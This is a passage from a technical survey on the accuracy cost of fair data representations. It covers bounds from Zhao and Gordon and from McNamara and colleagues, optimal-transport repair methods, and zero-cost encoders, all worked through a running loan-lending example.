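All these methods require the scores. The lower bound of Zhao and Gordon, mentioned earlier, needs only the two base rates. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, then

error in group a + error in group b ≥ |base rate of a − base rate of b|.

The proof takes two steps. Within a group, the base rate is the average of Y and the acceptance rate is the average of the decision. The two averages cannot differ by more than the share of people for whom Y and the decision differ, and that share is the group's error. So

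|base rate − acceptance rate| ≤ error, in each group.

By the triangle inequality, the distance between the base rates is at most the distance from a's base rate to a's acceptance rate, plus the gap between the acceptance rates, plus the distance from b's acceptance rate to b's base rate. The distance between each group's base rate and acceptance rate is at most that group's error, and the gap between the acceptance rates is zero under parity, so at least one group has an error of at least half the difference in base rates.

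The sum counts both groups equally, whatever their sizes. If group b were 5% of the population, a bank could keep the overall error low by setting the common acceptance rate to suit group a, even though nearly all of the mistakes would be in group b.

In the running example the bound is 0.5, but the optimal fair classifier's errors of 0.5 and 0.25 add up to 0.75. The slack of 0.25 comes from label noise, meaning that the records don't determine who will repay. A group's error is exactly the gap between its base rate and its acceptance rate, plus twice the smaller of its two kinds of mistake. The second term is needed because wrongly accepting a defaulter and wrongly refusing a good payer cancel out in the acceptance rate but still count as two errors. The bank accepts a random half of group a, wrongly refusing 37.5% of the group and wrongly accepting 12.5%. Twice 12.5% is 0.25, which accounts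 for all the slack. Group b adds none because the bank's only mistakes there are loans to defaulters.

If the records revealed exactly who would repay, the bound would have no slack. The bank could accept half of each group by taking two thirds of the good payers in a, and all the good payers in b plus a third of its defaulters. Each group would then have an error of 0.25, for a total of exactly 0.5. In their 2022 journal version, Zhao and Gordon construct an optimal randomised fair classifier to show that the bound is tight. They also extend the bound to more than two groups, where it has no closed formula but can be computed with a linear program. Xian and colleagues recover this result as the noiseless special case of their own.

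With noisy labels, the bound can be a poor guide to the price of fairness. In the running example, the Bayes classifier's error is 0.25 in each group. These errors add up to 0.5, which equals the bound, so the bound is compatible with a price of zero, but the true price is 0.125. Xian and colleagues point out that equal base rates don't guarantee a price of zero either. Suppose there are two groups of equal size. Everyone in the first has a score of 0.6, while in the second 60% have a score of 1 and 40% have a score of 0. Both base rates are 0.6, so the bound is zero. The Bayes classifier accepts all of the first group and 60% of the second, with an overall error of 0.20. Under parity, the best rule accepts 60% of each group, and the error rises to 0.24.

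For a representation that is only approximately fair, the middle term in the proof doesn't vanish. It is the gap in acceptance rates, which is never larger than the total variation distance between the two groups' codes. Zhao and Gordon therefore obtain

error in group a + error in group b ≥ |base rate of a − base rate of b| − total variation distance.

The timid encoder from earlier, which relabels a quarter of group a, has a distance of 0.25, so the bound falls to 0.25. The best classifier on its codes has errors of 0.375 and 0.25, which sum to 0.625, well above the bound. Zhao and Gordon give similar bounds for two other measures of distance, Jensen–Shannon and Hellinger, but these can be much weaker. At exact parity in the running example, the Jensen–Shannon bound is only about 0.09 (with logarithms to base 2) and the Hellinger bound about 0.07, compared with 0.5 from total variation.

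People often cite these inequalities as evidence that fair representations increase error. Zhao and Gordon conclude in the 2019 paper that "the better the representation, the larger the joint error". *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) likewise presents the bound as a consequence of using representations that are independent of the sensitive attribute, under which at least one group's error is at least half the difference in base rates. Both statements suggest comparing encoded data with raw data. On raw records that include S, the formula looks harmless because the total variation distance is 1, which makes the bound zero or negative.

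But that is a comparison with a user who is free to discriminate. The parity bound also holds for unencoded data, and so does the approximate version. Zhao and Gordon also prove that if the regulator gives the bank the raw records and limits the gap in acceptance rates to d, the two errors still add up to at least the difference in base rates minus d. The same bound applies to an encoder whose codes have a total variation distance of d. The cost of fair representation is the difference between what the bank can achieve in these two situations, so a bound that is identical in both doesn't measure it. Under exact parity in the running example, the bound is 0.5 for a fair classifier on the full records, for the coin-tossing encoder, whose cost is zero, and for the constant code, whose cost is 0.125.

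## Calculating and bounding the cost of a given representation

An encoder loses information only when it gives the same code to people whose original records differ. The cost depends on which people share a code. McNamara and colleagues give an exact formula for the cost of mistrust, which is the loss in the best attainable weighted sum of accuracy and fairness. They also give upper bounds for a data producer who has no target labels.

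### When merging people costs something

Take a bank that minimises R_Y − λ·R_S. Compared with refusing a person with record x, accepting them lowers this sum by

A(x) = P(Y = 1 | x) − c_Y − λ · (P(S = 1 | x) − c_S).

The target score is P(Y = 1 | x), and the group score is P(S = 1 | x), the probability that someone with record x belongs to group 1. On the original records, the best rule accepts whenever A(x) is at least zero. Compared with refusing everyone, this rule saves the population average of max(A(X), 0).

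After encoding, the bank has to treat everyone with code z alike. Accepting them is worth A(z), the average of A(x) over the people with that code, so the best rule on the codes saves the average of max(A(Z), 0). With E for the population average,

cost of mistrust = E[max(A(X), 0)] − E[max(A(Z), 0)].

For a single code, let G be the total gain from accepting the people with that code whom the bank would have accepted on the original records, and let L be the total loss from accepting the rest. With the original records, the bank gets G. With the code, it gets G − L if it accepts everyone and zero if it refuses everyone, so it falls short by L or G, whichever is smaller. If the bank would have made the same decision about everyone with this code, G or L is zero and the bank loses nothing by merging their records.

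McNamara and colleagues print the formula in another form:

E[min(P(Y = 1 | Z) − c_Y, λ(P(S = 1 | Z) − c_S))] − E[min(P(Y = 1 | X) − c_Y, λ(P(S = 1 | X) − c_S))].

The two forms agree because min(u, v) = u − max(u − v, 0), and encoding does not change the average of u. The paper adds that a code has a positive cost whenever the best decisions for its members differ. This is true except at ties, since a person with A(x) = 0 can join any code without adding to the cost.

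In the loan example, let S = 1 mean group a, and set λ, c_Y and c_S to one half. Then A is 0 for group a, 0.25 for people in group b with a long history and −0.25 for those in group b with a short one. The two group b cells each hold a quarter of the population, so the constant code has G = L = 0.0625. Its cost of mistrust is therefore 0.0625, or 0.125 in units of ordinary error, which matches the earlier figure. The coin-tossing encoder has no cost here because it merges each group b cell only with people from group a, for whom both decisions are equally good.

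For a representation that satisfies demographic parity exactly, the formula also gives the cost of fair representation. This is the smallest cost of mistrust over all λ, with c_S set to group 1's share of the population. For the constant code, the cost of mistrust in units of ordinary error is 0.25 at λ = 0, 0.125 at λ = 1/2 and 0.25 at λ = 1. The minimum over all λ is 0.125, which matches the cost of fair representation found earlier by direct comparison.

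This works because, with exact parity and this c_S, the cost of mistrust is never below the cost of fair representation, as noted earlier. Linear programming duality guarantees that at some λ no other rule beats the optimal fair classifier, and there the two costs are equal. (That λ is negative if group 1 is the group that the Bayes classifier disfavours.)

### Two merged points

The earlier example from McNamara and colleagues' appendix has two equally common feature values, with group scores of 0.6 and 0.4. Both cost thresholds are 0.5 and λ is 1. The encoder merges the two values, which gives the code a group score of 0.5.

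To see where the cost comes from, one can split it into two parts. With g* for the best rule on the codes and h* for the best rule on the original records,

cost of mistrust = [R_Y(g*) − R_Y(h*)] − λ · [R_S(g*) − R_S(h*)].

The first bracket is the accuracy part, and the rest, including its minus sign, is the fairness part. The first two rows of the table are McNamara and colleagues' cases, and the third is a variant with different target scores.

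| Target scores | A, first value | A, second value | A, merged | Accuracy part | Fairness part | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.55 and 0.5 | −0.05 | 0.1 | 0.025 | −0.025 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

In the first row, A is (0.7 − 0.5) − (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.1 for the first value and (0.9 − 0.5) − (0.4 − 0.5) = 0.5 for the second. The bank accepts everyone with or without the encoding, so the cost of the merger is zero.

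The second row is the case already described, in which the encoding doesn't reduce accuracy because people with the second value have a target score of exactly 0.5. After the merger the bank also refuses these people and loses a gain of 0.1 on half the population, so R_S falls by 0.05, from 0.3 to 0.25.

The third row shows that the parts can have opposite signs. On the original records, the bank refuses people with the first value, accepts those with the second, and is wrong 52.5% of the time. On the merged code, it accepts everyone and is wrong 47.5% of the time. The encoding makes the bank more accurate, but someone who measured only the error would miss that it also stops the bank from trading accuracy for fairness, which the bank preferred to do.

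### Bounding the cost without labels

The exact formula requires target scores, which may be unavailable, as when a credit bureau has no record of who defaulted. McNamara and colleagues propose reconstruction error as a substitute. They assume that the encoder's output f(x) lies in the same space as the original record x, so encoding replaces one record with another. For instance, it might change an income of 41,000 to 40,000. The average reconstruction error is the mean distance between x and f(x).

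They also assume that target scores satisfy a Lipschitz condition, meaning that for some constant l_Y, the target scores of any two records differ by at most l_Y times the distance between the records.

Their Theorem 1 concerns a bureau that picks the encoder with the smallest value of

average reconstruction error − λ · (lowest R_S that an adversary can reach from the codes).

The same encoder also minimises an upper bound on

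(lowest R_Y that an indifferent bank can reach from the codes) − l_Y · λ · (lowest R_S that an adversary can reach from the codes).

To see why, suppose an indifferent bank ignores the encoding and applies its old Bayes classifier to the altered records. Its decision about a person changes only if the target scores of x and f(x) lie on opposite sides of c_Y. The target score of x then differs from c_Y by at most l_Y times the distance between x and f(x), and this difference is the loss from the changed decision. The encoding therefore adds, on average, at most l_Y times the reconstruction error to R_Y, and a bank that adapts its classifier does at least as well. The quantity that matters is then at most a constant plus l_Y times the bureau's objective.

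This gives the bureau a principled objective, though minimising an upper bound may not minimise the quantity it bounds. The effective weight on fairness is l_Y·λ, so it is ten times as large for a target whose score changes ten times as steeply. The bureau therefore can't know how much weight it has given to fairness unless it knows the target.

Theorem 3 bounds the cost of mistrust itself. It adds a second smoothness condition, with constant l_S, for the group scores:

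cost of mistrust ≤ (l_Y + λ·l_S) · average reconstruction error.

The proof is similar. Between any two points, A changes by at most (l_Y + λ·l_S) times the distance between them. If the old rule treats x and f(x) differently, A(x) and A(f(x)) have opposite signs, so the absolute value of A(x) is at most the size of the difference between them. McNamara and colleagues' proof instead uses a point between x and f(x) where A is zero. Such a point may not exist when features are discrete, but comparing the signs doesn't require one. If λ is negative, the bound uses its absolute value.

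In the two-point example, the values are one unit apart, and the encoder moves everyone with the first value to the second. Half the people move by 1, so the average reconstruction error is 0.5. In both of McNamara and colleagues' cases, the target scores differ by 0.2 and the group scores also differ by 0.2, which gives a bound of (0.2 + 0.2) · 0.5 = 0.2. The true costs are 0 and 0.05.

The bound is loose in both examples. With target scores of 0.7 and 0.9, the move doesn't change any decision, but the bound still counts the full distance. With 0.3 and 0.5, a bank that kept its old rule would accept everyone and lose 0.3 on half the population, or 0.15 overall. The bound replaces this 0.3 with 0.4, the largest change in A that the smoothness constants allow. It also doesn't account for the bank changing its rule to refuse everyone, which would reduce the loss to 0.05.

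A more serious problem in practice is that the bound depends on l_Y, which is a property of the target. McNamara and colleagues present the bound as computable from the original and encoded records alone, but without labels the bureau has to assume a value for l_Y or get one from somebody else.

Even with known constants, the bound can be too large to be useful. When both cost thresholds are one half, |A| is at most (1 + λ)/2, so no encoder can have a cost of mistrust above (1 + λ)/4. In the loan example with λ = 1/2, this limit is 0.375. If a long history and membership of group a are recorded as 1 and their opposites as 0, and the constant code stands for the record "long history, group a", then l_Y is about 0.53, l_S is 1 and the average reconstruction error is about 0.60. The bound is then 0.62, which is ten times the true cost and well above the limit of 0.375. The bound is often too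 large for group-aware encoders, because two records that differ only in S have group scores of 0 and 1, which forces l_S to be large. Features unrelated to Y or S also inflate the reconstruction error if the encoder alters them.

Reconstruction error can overstate the cost of a representation. An encoder that subtracts 1,000 from every income has a large reconstruction error but no cost, because the bank can add the amount back. To avoid this problem, the bureau can apply any decoder to the codes and measure the distance between the original and decoded records. Decoding cannot add information, so a bound on the cost of the decoded records also holds for the codes. This method also extends Theorem 3 to encoders whose codes have a different number of dimensions from the records.

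No decoder can bring the bound to zero if the representation satisfies exact parity and the groups differ. Exact parity requires both groups' codes to have the same distribution, so their decoded records must also share one. The average distance between a record and its decoded version is therefore at least the smaller group's population share times the Wasserstein distance between the two groups' original distributions.

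### Moving both groups to a common distribution

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, had already built encoders on this idea, which they called repair. For a single numerical feature, the procedure is:

1. Find each person's rank within their own group.
2. Look up the value at that rank in every group.
3. Replace the person's value with the median of those values.

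In an example with invented test scores, women have a mean of 550 and a standard deviation of 100, and men have a mean of 400 and a standard deviation of 50. After repair, both groups have a mean of 475 and a standard deviation of 75. A man with 500 points and a woman with 750 are each two standard deviations above their group's mean, so both scores become 625. The repair keeps everyone's rank within their group, and the new distribution has the smallest total Wasserstein distance to the groups' original distributions.

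When there are several features, Feldman and colleagues repair each one separately, which does not guarantee parity. Suppose two yes-or-no features always agree in one group and always disagree in the other, and each is "yes" for half of each group. Each feature then has the same distribution in both groups, so the repair changes nothing, but anyone who sees both features can tell which group a person belongs to.

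Feldman and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy rather than bounding it. They trained a support vector machine and calculated its share of correct decisions, averaged over the two outcome classes. On the Adult census data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, full repair by gender lowered this score from about 74% to 72%. On the German Credit data, repair by age lowered it from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. These drops are relative to unrepaired data, so they include the price of fairness.

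A bound followed in *Obtaining Fairness using Optimal Transport Theory*, which Gordaliza, Del Barrio and colleagues (2019) published a year after a preprint of the same title by del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018). It applies to what they call total repair, which moves all the features together, using a separate map for each group, until both groups have the same distribution. Suppose that within each group the target score is smooth with constant K. Then, according to the theorem,

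best error on repaired data − Bayes error on (X, S) ≤ 2√2 · K · √(Σ P(S = s) · W_s²), summed over both groups.

W_s is the Wasserstein distance from group s to the common distribution, based on squared distances. The right-hand side is smallest when the common distribution is the barycenter of the two groups, weighted by their sizes. It then equals 2√2 · K · √(P(S = 0) · P(S = 1)) · W, where W is the distance between the two groups. (The last line of the derivation in the preprint has a different expression, with W squared, which doesn't follow from the theorem.)

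For Feldman and colleagues' test scores, W is about 158 points if the scores are normally distributed. With groups of equal size, the bound is about 224 · K. If the chance of success never rises by more than one percentage point per ten test points, K is 0.001, and the error can rise by at most about 22 percentage points.

The baseline is the most accurate classifier that may use S and has no fairness constraint. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) describes the result as a bound on the price of fairness. In the terms used here, the left-hand side is the price of fairness plus the cost of fair representation. A valid bound on this sum would also bound the cost of fair representation, but loosely whenever the price of fairness is high.

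But the theorem needs the extra assumption that the user knows each person's group, S, as well as the repaired features. Its proof applies the Bayes classifier for the original data to the repaired features, and that classifier uses S. Suppose two groups of equal size both have a feature that is 1 for half their members and 2 for the rest. In one group the target scores for these values are 0.9 and 0.1, and in the other they are 0.1 and 0.9. The distributions already match, so there is nothing to repair and the bound is zero. A classifier with access to S can accept the half of each group that has a score of 0.9, which satisfies parity and is wrong 10% of the time, so the price of fairness is zero. Without S, both values have a target score of 0.5 and every rule is wrong half the time, so the cost of fair representation is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

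The theorem holds if people with the same features have the same target score in both groups. If they don't, the bound can be repaired by adding 4 · P(S = 0) · P(S = 1) times the average gap between the two groups' target scores at the same repaired features. In the example this adds 0.8, which covers the loss but is far from tight. Theorem 3 of McNamara and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because an encoder that uses S must have S among its features, so erasing S counts towards the reconstruction error. Agarwal and Deshpande say that most work on total repair offers weak accuracy guarantees or none.

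The measured losses are smaller than such bounds suggest. Del Barrio and colleagues trained two classifiers on five numerical features of the Adult data and applied them to repaired test records. The acceptance ratio in the table is the rate of positive predictions for women divided by the rate for men, so 1 means parity.

| Classifier | Test data | Error | Acceptance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | original | 20.6% | 0.50 |
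| Logistic regression | repaired one feature at a time | 21.3% | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression | total repair | 20.8% | 1.00 |
| Random forest | original | 16.8% | 0.48 |
| Random forest | repaired one feature at a time | 21.5% | 1.09 |
| Random forest | total repair | 20.5% | 1.00 |

They did not retrain the classifiers on repaired data, so the figures are for a bank that keeps its existing classifiers, and the random forest's loss of 3.7 points might shrink with retraining. A recent neural method does about as well. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, Montesuma (2026) trains a network that gradually moves each group's records to the barycenter. On Adult, this raised the acceptance ratio from 0.509 to 1.013 and lowered accuracy by about 1.2 percentage points, again relative to the unrepaired data.

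A bureau that finds full repair too costly can move each value only part of the way to its repaired value, as Feldman and colleagues do. Del Barrio and colleagues show that this can leave the worst user as able to discriminate as before. Suppose one group's feature is uniform between 10 and 11 and the other's is uniform between −11 and −10. After every value has moved 95% of the way to its repaired value, the two ranges still don't overlap, so a hostile bank can tell the groups apart perfectly. Partial repair has reduced the Wasserstein distance between the groups, but the worst user's gap in acceptance rates depends on how much the groups overlap.

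Random repair, proposed as an alternative to partial movement, replaces each record with its fully repaired version with some probability and otherwise leaves it unchanged. If that probability is 95%, the total variation distance between the groups is at most 0.05, whatever the original distributions were. A fixed classifier's error is the average of its errors on repaired and original data, weighted by the probability of repair. On the Adult dataset, the random forest needed 50% repair by either method for the confidence interval of its acceptance ratio to reach 0.8, a common legal benchmark in the United States. At that level, its error was 19.3% with random repair and 20.8% with partial movement.

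### The cost to individual fairness

Equalising groups can also mean treating similar people differently. In Feldman and colleagues' example, a man and a woman who both scored 500 receive repaired scores of 625 and 437.5. A bank that accepts everyone above 500 would treat them alike if it used the original scores, but would accept only the man if it used the repaired ones.

Dwork and colleagues defined individual fairness as the requirement that the decisions for any two people differ by no more than the distance between the people, under some agreed measure. McNamara and colleagues' Theorem 4 limits how often an encoding breaks a relaxed version of this requirement. For a chosen tolerance ε, let δ be the share of people whom the encoder moves by more than ε. If any rule that is individually fair on the original records is applied to the encoded ones, then for at most a share 2δ of randomly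 chosen pairs, the decisions differ by more than the distance between the two people plus 2ε.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The probability that the encoding moves at least one member of a random pair by more than ε is at most 2δ. In every other pair, the encoding increases the distance between the two people by at most 2ε, and the rule's decisions for them differ by at most this new distance.

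If the encoder moves 3% of people by more than 0.05, then at least 94% of pairs are safe, in the sense that two people at a distance of 0.1 have acceptance probabilities at most 0.2 apart. This may not protect similar people, because most random pairs are dissimilar and the other 6% could include every pair of close neighbours in the data. The theorem can also be far too pessimistic. For example, a constant code, which represents everyone identically, moves almost everyone a long way, but no bank can use it to treat two people differently.

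### What the 2019 experiments estimated

McNamara and colleagues tested their approach on Adult, with gender as S, and on the ProPublica data about 7,214 criminal offences in Florida, with African-American ethnicity as S. They trained a neural encoder on the Theorem 1 objective for several values of λ. They alternated this training with that of a second network, which estimated group scores from the codes. They held out 30% of the data for testing.

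The experiments did not measure the cost of mistrust or any classifier's error in predicting Y. They used no target variable, although the paper mentions income and reoffending as possible choices. The paper reports two proxies as costs, the average reconstruction error and the share of records that the encoder moved by more than a tenth of the average record's length (its distance from zero). Both proxies rose with λ on both datasets, while the estimated unfairness of the worst user fell. Converting the first proxy into a bound on the cost of mistrust would require l_Y and l_S, which the experiments did not estimate.

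## Building a representation with no added cost for one known task

A bureau that knows which outcome the bank wants to predict can reduce the cost of fair representation to zero. The easiest way is to compute the optimal fair classifier's decision for each applicant and give the bank that decision instead of the applicant's record.

### Releasing the decision

Let Z be 1 for people the classifier accepts and 0 for people it refuses. A bank that sees only Z can do no more than choose two numbers, the shares g(1) and g(0) that it accepts among people with each code. Its acceptance rate in group s is

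g(0) + (g(1) − g(0)) · P(Z = 1 | S = s).

The gap between the groups is therefore the original classifier's gap multiplied by |g(1) − g(0)|, which is at most 1, so no rule on Z can treat the groups more unequally than the released decision did. If the bank follows the released decision, its error equals that of the optimal fair classifier. Since the added cost is never negative, it is zero here.

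Two encoders from earlier are examples of this. The one that tosses a fair coin for everyone in group a gives the code "long" to exactly the people the optimal classifier accepts under exact parity. The one that relabels only a quarter of group a gives "long" to exactly the people accepted by the best classifier with a 25-point gap.

Kozdoba and colleagues give the general statement as Lemma 3.1 in the 2025 revision of their paper. It has two halves:

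- For any classifier there is a representation with only two values whose best attainable error is no higher than the classifier's error, and whose total variation distance between the groups is no larger than the classifier's gap in acceptance rates.
- For any representation, however many values it has, there is a classifier on it whose error is no higher than the representation's best attainable error and whose gap is no larger than the representation's total variation distance.

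The proof of the first half uses the decision itself as Z. The proof of the second half uses the most accurate classifier on Z, whose gap can't exceed the total variation distance because that distance bounds the gap of every rule on Z. Together, the two halves imply that representations and classifiers have the same fairness-accuracy frontier. At every tolerance, some encoder with only two codes has a cost of zero, though different tolerances generally require different encoders.

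The lemma applies to two groups, a binary target and plain error rates. Kozdoba and colleagues warn that its first half may fail for other measures of performance. For instance, a bank that wants accurate probabilities loses information when everyone it might accept has the same code.

The lemma covers only demographic parity, but the formula above also works for equal opportunity, predictive equality and equalized odds. Applied only to people who would repay, it shows that no rule on Z has a larger gap in false negative rates than the released decision. Applied only to defaulters, it shows the same for false positive rates. Releasing the best decision under any of these three criteria therefore also has no added cost.

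This representation is less safe when there are more than two possible decisions and the regulator limits the gap for each one separately. Suppose there are four loan sizes, and group a gets each of the first two 5 percentage points more often than group b and each of the last two 5 points less often. Each gap is within a 5-point limit, but a user who treats the codes for the first two sizes as "yes" creates a gap of 10 points.

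### Leaving the bank a choice

Agarwal and Deshpande build an encoder that hands over more than a decision and still costs nothing. Their Theorem 5 is for exact demographic parity. As before, a cell is a set of people with the same record. The construction is:

1. Within each group, rank the cells from the highest score to the lowest, merging cells with equal scores. Each cell then covers an interval between 0 and 1. A cell with the top 25% of its group covers 0 to 0.25.
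2. Give each person a rank drawn at random from their cell's interval.
3. Collect the end points of all the intervals in both groups. These cut the line from 0 to 1 into slices.
4. Use the slice that contains a person's rank as their code.

(Agarwal and Deshpande describe the second step as splitting cells at random, which comes to the same thing.)

In the running example, group a is a single cell that covers the whole line, while group b's score changes at 1/2. This gives two slices, one containing a random half of group a together with (x1, b), the long histories in group b, and the other containing everyone else. Each slice is half group a and half group b, so the first code has a score of (0.75 + 0.5)/2 = 5/8 and the second has a score of (0.75 + 0)/2 = 3/8. A bank that accepts the first and refuses the second misjudges 3/8 of the people with each code, so its error is 0.375.

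The encoder is fair because the ranks in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A slice from r to r′ therefore contains a share r′ − r of both group a and group b, so Z is independent of S. The encoder adds no cost because an optimal fair classifier accepts the same top fraction of each group, and this fraction can always be one of the end points. The bank can reproduce that classifier by accepting all the slices above the end point.

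The slices also serve banks with different priorities. Suppose a false positive has weight c and a false negative has weight 1 − c. Accepting a person with score u instead of refusing them changes the weighted error by

c · (1 − u) − (1 − c) · u = c − u.

Whatever c is, the bank still prefers the people with the highest scores at any given acceptance rate. As the acceptance rate rises through a slice, the weighted error changes at a constant rate, so an end point is still optimal. Only the choice of end point depends on c, and the bank can make that choice itself. A cautious bank and a generous one can therefore use the same codes, and the encoding doesn't increase the weighted error for either.

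A released decision doesn't have this property, but the running example is too coarse to show it because its two encoders are the same. Suppose the records of group a contain one more useful feature, which splits its 400 members into 100 with a score of 0.9 and 300 with a score of 0.7. The group's base rate is still 75%. Group b is unchanged, so there are now three slices.

| Slice | From group a | From group b | Would repay | Would default | Score |
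|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 100 with score 0.9 | 100 with long history | 140 | 60 | 0.70 |
| 1/4 to 1/2 | 100 with score 0.7 | 100 with long history | 120 | 80 | 0.60 |
| 1/2 to 1 | 200 with score 0.7 | 200 with short history | 140 | 260 | 0.35 |

If both kinds of mistake count equally, the bank does best by accepting the first two slices, and it makes 280 mistakes. It could do just as well with a two-valued code that merges those two slices.

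Now suppose that a default costs the bank twice as much as turning away a good payer. With three codes, the bank accepts only the first slice. It loses 2 · 60 = 120 on that slice, 120 on the second and 140 on the third, for a total of 380, which is also the fair optimum on the full records. With the two-valued code, it must accept or refuse the first two slices together. Accepting them loses 2 · 140 = 280 and refusing them loses 260, so the bank refuses everyone and loses 400. The two-valued code therefore adds 20 to this bank's losses, though it adds nothing for a bank that weighs both mistakes equally.

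The bureau could instead release one fair decision for each weighting, provided that all of them depend on the same random rank. Suppose everyone in group a has the same score, while the score in group b changes at rank 1/4 and again at rank 1/2. The bureau releases a strict decision that accepts a quarter of each group and a lenient one that accepts half. If it randomizes the two decisions separately, an eighth of group a passes the strict test and fails the lenient one. Nobody in group b does, so anyone with that combination must be in group a, even though each decision is fair on its own.

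### Equal false positive rates

Theorem 6 of Agarwal and Deshpande gives the same result for predictive equality. The length of each cell's interval is now the cell's share of its group's future defaulters rather than its share of the whole group. In the running example, people with long histories make up 100 of the 300 defaulters in group b, so the cut is at 1/3. A random third of group a and everyone in (x1, b) get the first code, and everyone else gets the second.

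A third of each group's defaulters then has the first code. Any rule on the codes produces equal false positive rates, although acceptance rates can still differ. The scores of the two codes are 0.6 and about 0.43. A bank that accepts the first and refuses the second has an error of 0.417, which is the fair optimum for this criterion. (A cell with a score of 1 has an interval of length zero. Its members can have a code of their own, because accepting them doesn't affect false positive rates.)

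For equal opportunity, the construction uses the good payers instead of the defaulters. In the running example, the encoder gives one code to everyone with a long history and the other to everyone with a short history. The short histories include no good payers, so refusing them doesn't affect false negative rates. This encoder uses neither a coin flip nor the sensitive attribute, and the bank can reach the Bayes error of 0.25.

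Both of these versions need labels to make the encoder fair. Under demographic parity, the bureau uses labels only to learn the scores, which affect accuracy but not fairness. Under predictive equality, it must also know how many future defaulters each cell contains. Suppose it believes that 60% of (x1, b) would repay, when the truth is 50%. It then expects 80 defaulters there and 280 in group b as a whole, so it gives the first code to 80/280, or 2/7, of group a. The true shares of defaulters with that code are 29% in group a and 33% in group b, so a hostile bank can create a gap of almost 5 points. Under demographic parity, the same mistake wouldn't change the encoding, because the cells would stay in the same order.

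### When the scores are wrong

Avoiding any added cost depends on knowing the scores, even under demographic parity. Xian and colleagues prove that their procedure for adjusting a model's output produces a fair decision from any scores, and that wrong scores reduce only its accuracy. Their limit on the extra error, given earlier, also applies when a bureau releases the decision, since the bank can follow that decision.

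Suppose the bureau's model gives everyone in group b a score of 0.25, because it has missed the difference between long and short histories. Each group is then a single cell and there is only one slice, so everyone gets the same code. The encoding is perfectly fair and costs 0.125. (The limit from Xian and colleagues is 0.25 here.)

This model is also perfectly calibrated within each group, meaning that among people with a given score, the share who would repay equals that score. In group b, exactly 25% would repay. Xian and colleagues show that with calibrated scores, their procedure finds the best fair classifier that can be derived from those scores. This is weaker than a guarantee of zero cost, because the scores may have lost information that was in the records. A bureau that has checked only calibration therefore can't conclude that its encoder adds no cost.

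The fairness guarantee also requires the bureau to know how common each score is in each group, which in practice it estimates from a sample. When the number of distinct scores is finite, Xian and colleagues bound the resulting extra gap between groups by a quantity that grows with the square root of the number of scores and shrinks with the square root of the group's sample size. The smaller group therefore usually limits how close to parity the bureau can get.

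### Taking away the coin or the sensitive attribute

The argument for releasing the decision also works when the classifier is not randomized or does not use S. If the law forbids the use of S, the best group-blind fair decision is itself a group-blind representation, and its cost is zero compared with other group-blind classifiers. The same holds for deterministic rules. A cost appears only when the encoder is more restricted than the classifier it is compared with.

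In the running example, a deterministic encoder that may use S gives everyone in group a the same code, because they all have the same record. Exact parity then requires everyone in group b to have that code too. The encoder is therefore constant and its error is 0.5, so its cost relative to the randomised optimum of 0.375 is 0.125. A bank can't make up for this by randomising its own decisions, because it no longer knows which applicants to randomise for.

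The earlier argument about group-blind classifiers applies to the codes of a group-blind encoder, even if the encoder uses randomness. Under exact parity, long and short histories must lead to the same distribution of codes, so the code gives no information about the person and the error is again 0.5. This is 0.125 higher than the error of the group-aware baseline and equal to that of the group-blind one.

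With some tolerance for unfairness, the two restrictions have different effects. These are the lowest errors a bank can reach with the best encoder of each kind:

| Encoder | Exact parity | 25-point gap allowed | 50-point gap allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses coins and S | 0.375 | 0.3125 | 0.25 |
| Uses S but no coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Uses coins but not S | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 |

The deterministic encoder gains nothing until the limit reaches 50 points, when it can separate the two histories completely. At 25 points its cost is 0.1875, more than at exact parity, because the baseline improves and the encoder doesn't. The group-blind encoder improves steadily, and its cost at 25 points falls to 0.0625. For example, it can leave long histories as they are and relabel half of the short ones as long.

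If no two people in a group share a score, everyone has an exact rank and the bureau doesn't need to draw one at random. It can release the rank itself, which is spread evenly in both groups and works for every weighting. This is Feldman and colleagues' repair applied to the score instead of to each feature. If people do share scores, Xian and colleagues suggest first adding a little random noise, which orders tied people by chance. With two classes and Laplace noise of scale 0.001, the noise adds at most 0.002 to the error.

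### Objections to tossing coins

Besides inconsistent answers, *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* (2022) gives another reason to avoid randomised classifiers, which is that an attacker can exploit them by trying repeatedly. For an encoder, repeated requests also threaten the fairness guarantee. In the running example, everyone in group b has a fixed code, while a coin toss decides the code for each person in group a. If the bureau tosses a new coin for each request, a bank that asks twice about every applicant will see two different codes for half of group a and for nobody in group b. Accepting only those people produces a 50-point gap between the groups' acceptance rates. After ten requests per applicant, the bank can identify 99.8% of group a.

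This can happen without bad intent, for example when a former borrower whose record was in the training data applies again. The bureau therefore has to draw each person's rank once and keep it, or compute it from something fixed, such as an identity number.

That makes the code consistent over time, but two people with identical records can still receive different codes. A bank that follows the codes accepts about 200 of the 400 identical applicants in group a and refuses the others. Avoiding this would require a deterministic encoder, which in this example loses 12.5 percentage points of accuracy under exact parity. The same difficulty arises for people who are similar rather than identical. *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* reports that an earlier method of making randomised classifiers deterministic typically gives similar individuals very different predictions. Whether such differences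 in treatment are acceptable probably depends on the decision. People accept lotteries for school places more readily than they would for loans or bail.

### When the law restricts the use of S

The other permission may not be available. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of the US Supreme Court's ban on the use of race in college admissions. The paper studies the case in which S is available for training but not when the decision is made. Its results suggest that the table above understates the difficulty, because the table assumes that the bureau knows the whole distribution.

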